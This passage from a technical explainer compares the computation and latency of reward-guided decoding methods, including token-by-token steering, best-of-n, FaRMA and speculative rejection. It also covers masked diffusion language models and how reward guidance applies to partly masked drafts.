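Suppose a scorer evaluates $k$ candidate tokens at each of $m$ steps. If it rereads the text each time, it processes on the order of $km^2$ tokens, as Deng and Raffel point out. A causal scorer with a key-value cache processes only $km$. For $k = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this reduces the work from about 5 million tokens to 10,000. However, the cache takes up more GPU memory as $k$ grows.

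Deng and Raffel calculated the total computation required for reward-augmented decoding with GPT-2 Small as the scorer. It was 3.4 times that of unguided generation for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. An older method, PPLM, required 4 times as much computation as unguided generation at both sizes. PPLM changes the base model's hidden states during generation, so the computation it requires grows with the base model.

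With a cached scorer, the extra computation relative to the base model is roughly $k$ times the ratio of the scorer's size to the base model's. For $k = 10$, Rashid and colleagues give an overhead of 4.3 for GPT2-large, where the scorer has about 43% as many parameters as the base model, and 0.47 for Llama-2-7b, where the scorer is about 20 times smaller than the base model. They give best-of-10 an overhead of 9, for the nine additional responses. That figure excludes scoring, which takes as much arithmetic as in token-by-token steering because the scorer processes ten tokens for every token of the final response in both cases. The next table includes scoring and gives the total computation as a multiple of that for one unguided response.

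| | GPT2-large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token steering: writing | 1 | 1 |
| Token-by-token steering: scoring | 4.3 | 0.47 |
| **Total** | **5.3** | **1.47** |
| Best-of-10: writing | 10 | 10 |
| Best-of-10: scoring | 4.3 | 0.47 |
| **Total** | **14.3** | **10.47** |

These estimates probably understate the computation needed for token-by-token steering. The scorer in both cases was DeBERTa, an encoder without a causal mask, so a new token changes the hidden states of all the earlier ones. It therefore can't reuse a cache in the ordinary way and has to reprocess the prefix for each candidate. Best-of-10 avoids this problem because the encoder processes each finished response only once.

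### Measured times

The amount of arithmetic doesn't predict speed well when memory or software is the bottleneck. In the later study that introduced FaRMA, Rashid and colleagues counted the calls to each model and measured the total time. The table shows the results for Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-1B and a scorer of the same size. The last column is the total time divided by the number of calls.

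| Method | Base model calls per summary | Scorer calls per summary | Time for 100 summaries | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 min | 29 ms |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 min | 29 ms |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 min | 26 ms |
| Cascade reward sampling | 305 | 33 | 17 min | 30 ms |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 min | 28 ms |

Unguided generation took 2 minutes, as did models trained with DPO or PPO, which need no extra computation when they answer. The time per call is almost the same for every method, so nearly all of the differences come from the number of calls. FaRMA is about six times faster than ARGS because it calls the scorer only once per token. On dialogue, where the scorer had 2.8 billion parameters, FaRMA took 5 minutes and the three slowest methods took 26 to 31. Halving the size of the scorer reduced FaRMA's time to 3 minutes.

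A better implementation could narrow these gaps. The A100 described above would fetch the weights of a one-billion-parameter model in about a millisecond, so most of the 29 milliseconds probably came from software overhead or a slower GPU. ARGS could also score its ten candidates as one batch, which would take little longer than scoring one.

Cascade reward sampling made few calls to the scorer, but the base model generated several times as many tokens as the method kept. The program has to finish and score one segment before it can determine whether another is needed, so each rejection adds to the waiting time. The number of rejections also depends on the reward threshold. Rashid and colleagues note that a higher threshold could produce better rewards but take much longer.

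### How long the reader waits

A chat program usually displays text as the model writes it. Best-of-n can't do this, because the program must finish and score all $n$ responses before choosing one to show. It therefore has to wait for the longest candidate, even if it picks a shorter one. Blockwise selection can display each block as soon as it is chosen.

The next table gives the shortest possible times for a 1,000-token response, using the figures above for the 7-billion-parameter model and the A100. It assumes a causal scorer of the same size with its own cache, and leaves out the prompt and the time to fetch cached vectors.

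| Method | First text appears after | Response complete after |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.007 s | 7.0 s |
| Best-of-10 | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Blockwise, 10 candidates of 32 tokens | 0.24 s | 7.5 s |
| Token by token, 10 candidates in one batch | 0.014 s | 14 s |
| Token by token, 10 candidates one at a time | 0.077 s | 77 s |

Blockwise selection generates and scores as much text as best-of-10 and takes about as long, but the reader sees the first words after a quarter of a second. Token-by-token steering does far less arithmetic than either method but takes twice as long, even with a batched scorer, because each token requires a pass of the base model and then a pass of the scorer. A scorer like FaRMA's avoids this wait if it runs on a second GPU, because it takes the same prefix as the base model and doesn't need the candidate tokens.

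Software for serving language models also separates generating from scoring. vLLM, an open-source serving program, runs reward models as "pooling" models with a separate interface for requests, according to its documentation page *Reward Usages*. The "classify" task returns one result for a whole text, by default from the last token's hidden state. The "token_classify" task returns a result for every token, and process reward models use it with a setting that selects the ends of steps.

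A program that steers generation through such a server has to alternate between generation requests and scoring requests. If each scoring request adds 5 milliseconds, token-by-token steering adds 5 seconds over 1,000 tokens, while blockwise selection with 32-token blocks adds 0.16 seconds. Best-of-n can send all its finished responses together.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Dai and Du observe that sampling complete responses wastes computation on those that go wrong early. Speculative rejection reduces this waste. It starts many responses in parallel, scores the unfinished texts with the reward model, drops the lowest-scoring ones and continues the rest. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring response, as best-of-n does.

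If the program starts 64 responses, drops 32 of them a quarter of the way through and drops 16 more at the midpoint, it writes half as many tokens as best-of-64. The time falls by less than half if the GPU still had spare capacity, because a pass then takes about as long for 16 responses as for 32.

The saving in memory can matter more. An A100 with 80 gigabytes has 66 left after loading the 7-billion-parameter model, enough to cache about 126,000 tokens, or 126 responses of 1,000 tokens. If the scorer runs on another GPU, the same memory holds 503 responses of 250 tokens. Speculative rejection could start with those 503, halve the number at 250 tokens and again at 500, and finish with about 126. It would therefore choose from four times as many openings as best-of-126.

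The program may drop a response that would have turned out best. In the earlier model of independent block contributions, keeping the top half of 64 responses after the first quarter retains the eventual best one about 90% of the time. That falls to 50% if the partial scores are no better than chance, so the method works only with a reward model that can rank unfinished responses to the same prompt.

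### Models that fill in many positions at once

Masked diffusion language models write several tokens per pass. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. During training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with a mask symbol, and the network learns to predict the missing tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate a response, the program starts with only masks, has the network predict a token for each, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. The number of passes depends on how many tokens the program keeps each time, not directly on the length of the response.

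The network predicts each masked token separately, so the tokens may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where each word would be fine next to a different word. In the two-token example from the proofs, the base model writes b first 40% of the time and b second 34% of the time, but it writes bb only 4% of the time. A program that fills both positions independently writes bb 13.6% of the time, even though the probability at each position is exact.

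*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that traces the loss of quality in parallel generation to this independence assumption. Practical systems limit this loss by keeping only the predictions in which the network is most confident. Some also mask doubtful tokens again later so the network can correct its mistakes.

Most large systems write in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. This lets them produce responses of any length and reuse a key-value cache for completed blocks. The block size is 16 tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 in the open model LLaDA and 256 in Google's Gemma Diffusion, which starts from random tokens instead of masks. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that smaller blocks gave better results.

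Kuleshov and colleagues report speeds of thousands of tokens per second, citing the developers of Gemma Diffusion and of Mercury 2, a commercial model. By contrast, *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* measured much lower throughput for a diffusion model than for an ordinary one, and batching stopped helping the diffusion model at about 8 responses, compared with 16 for the ordinary one. But each pass in that test processed a block of 32 positions and produced only one token on average, so the model did the extra work of diffusion without the main benefit of generating several tokens per pass.

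The number of passes and the load on the GPU can explain much of this disagreement. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model finishes a 32-token block in 8 passes. For a single response, memory is the bottleneck, so the A100 could produce about 570 tokens per second, compared with 143 for an ordinary model. But each token takes 8 times as much arithmetic, so the ordinary model would be faster with a large enough batch. Diffusion is therefore better suited to answering one user quickly than to generating many candidates for best-of-n efficiently.

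Comparisons of quality are also unsettled. Some studies found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much training computation to reach the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kuleshov and colleagues note that later work improved on this. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that perplexity is a poor guide to behaviour during generation. Masked diffusion has the best perplexity among diffusion methods, but methods that generate in blocks can use a cache and run substantially faster.

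### Reward guidance on a partly masked draft

The exact rule for steering a diffusion model has the same form as the next-token rule. Let $d$ be the current draft and $d'$ a possible next draft. The soft value $V(d)$ works as it does for a prefix, except that the average runs over the finished texts that the base model could produce from $d$. Madhow and colleagues use the rule

$$\pi^*(d' \mid d) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(d' \mid d)\,\exp\left(\frac{V(d') - V(d)}{\beta}\right)$$

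A prefix is simply a draft in which all the masks come at the end.

The program can fill the positions in any order without changing the response probabilities, provided the soft values and the base model's probabilities are exact. In the two-token example, suppose it fills the second position first. Responses with b in that position have an average weight of $(0.30 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 16)/0.34 = 2.76$, so the rule gives b probability $0.34 \times 2.76/1.6 = 0.5875$. After choosing b there, the program fills the first position with b 68% of the time, so the response bb again has probability 0.40.

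Scoring a draft is at least as difficult as scoring a prefix. A reward model trained on finished responses has never seen mask symbols, and a draft may lack words anywhere in the text. Madhow and colleagues therefore train a separate network to estimate the soft value. At each step, the base model proposes a next draft, and the program accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{V(d') - B(d)}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

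where $B(d)$ is a learned threshold. After a rejection, the base model proposes another draft. A single threshold for all drafts would have to be as high as the highest possible value, and the program would then reject most proposals. The learned threshold adapts to the current draft, which saves many calls but makes the sampling slightly inexact.

In one experiment, LLaDA-8B had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A, B and C. Each correct initial earned a third of a point. The story is hard to score before it is finished because the model may not place the end of a sentence until the last step.

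| Method | Mean reward | Calls to LLaDA, relative to unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Learned threshold, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Learned threshold, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Single threshold, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.923 | 12.60 |

The margins of error are about 0.02, so the learned threshold did about as well as best-of-2 with 20 to 40% fewer calls. These figures leave out the computation needed to train and run the value network. The method also achieved a better trade-off than best-of-n in a test with a learned reward model and 102 prompts from outside the training set. In every prompt, the model had to complete a polite but firm refusal, and Madhow and colleagues say the method still needs larger tests.

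Standard masked diffusion has another disadvantage for guidance, because it never changes a token after filling it in. Kuleshov and colleagues say guidance works especially well when the model can revise tokens repeatedly, either by masking them again or by starting from random tokens. Like backtracking in VGB, this makes it possible to use a later score to correct an earlier choice.

Diffusion also makes it harder to compute the probability of a finished text. An ordinary language model computes it exactly in one pass, but a masked diffusion model averages its predictions over many random maskings, which gives only a lower bound on the log-probability. Rewards based on the ratio of two models' probabilities, such as the DPO reward, therefore require an approximation. Kuleshov and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the standard algorithms require the probability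 of each sampled response.
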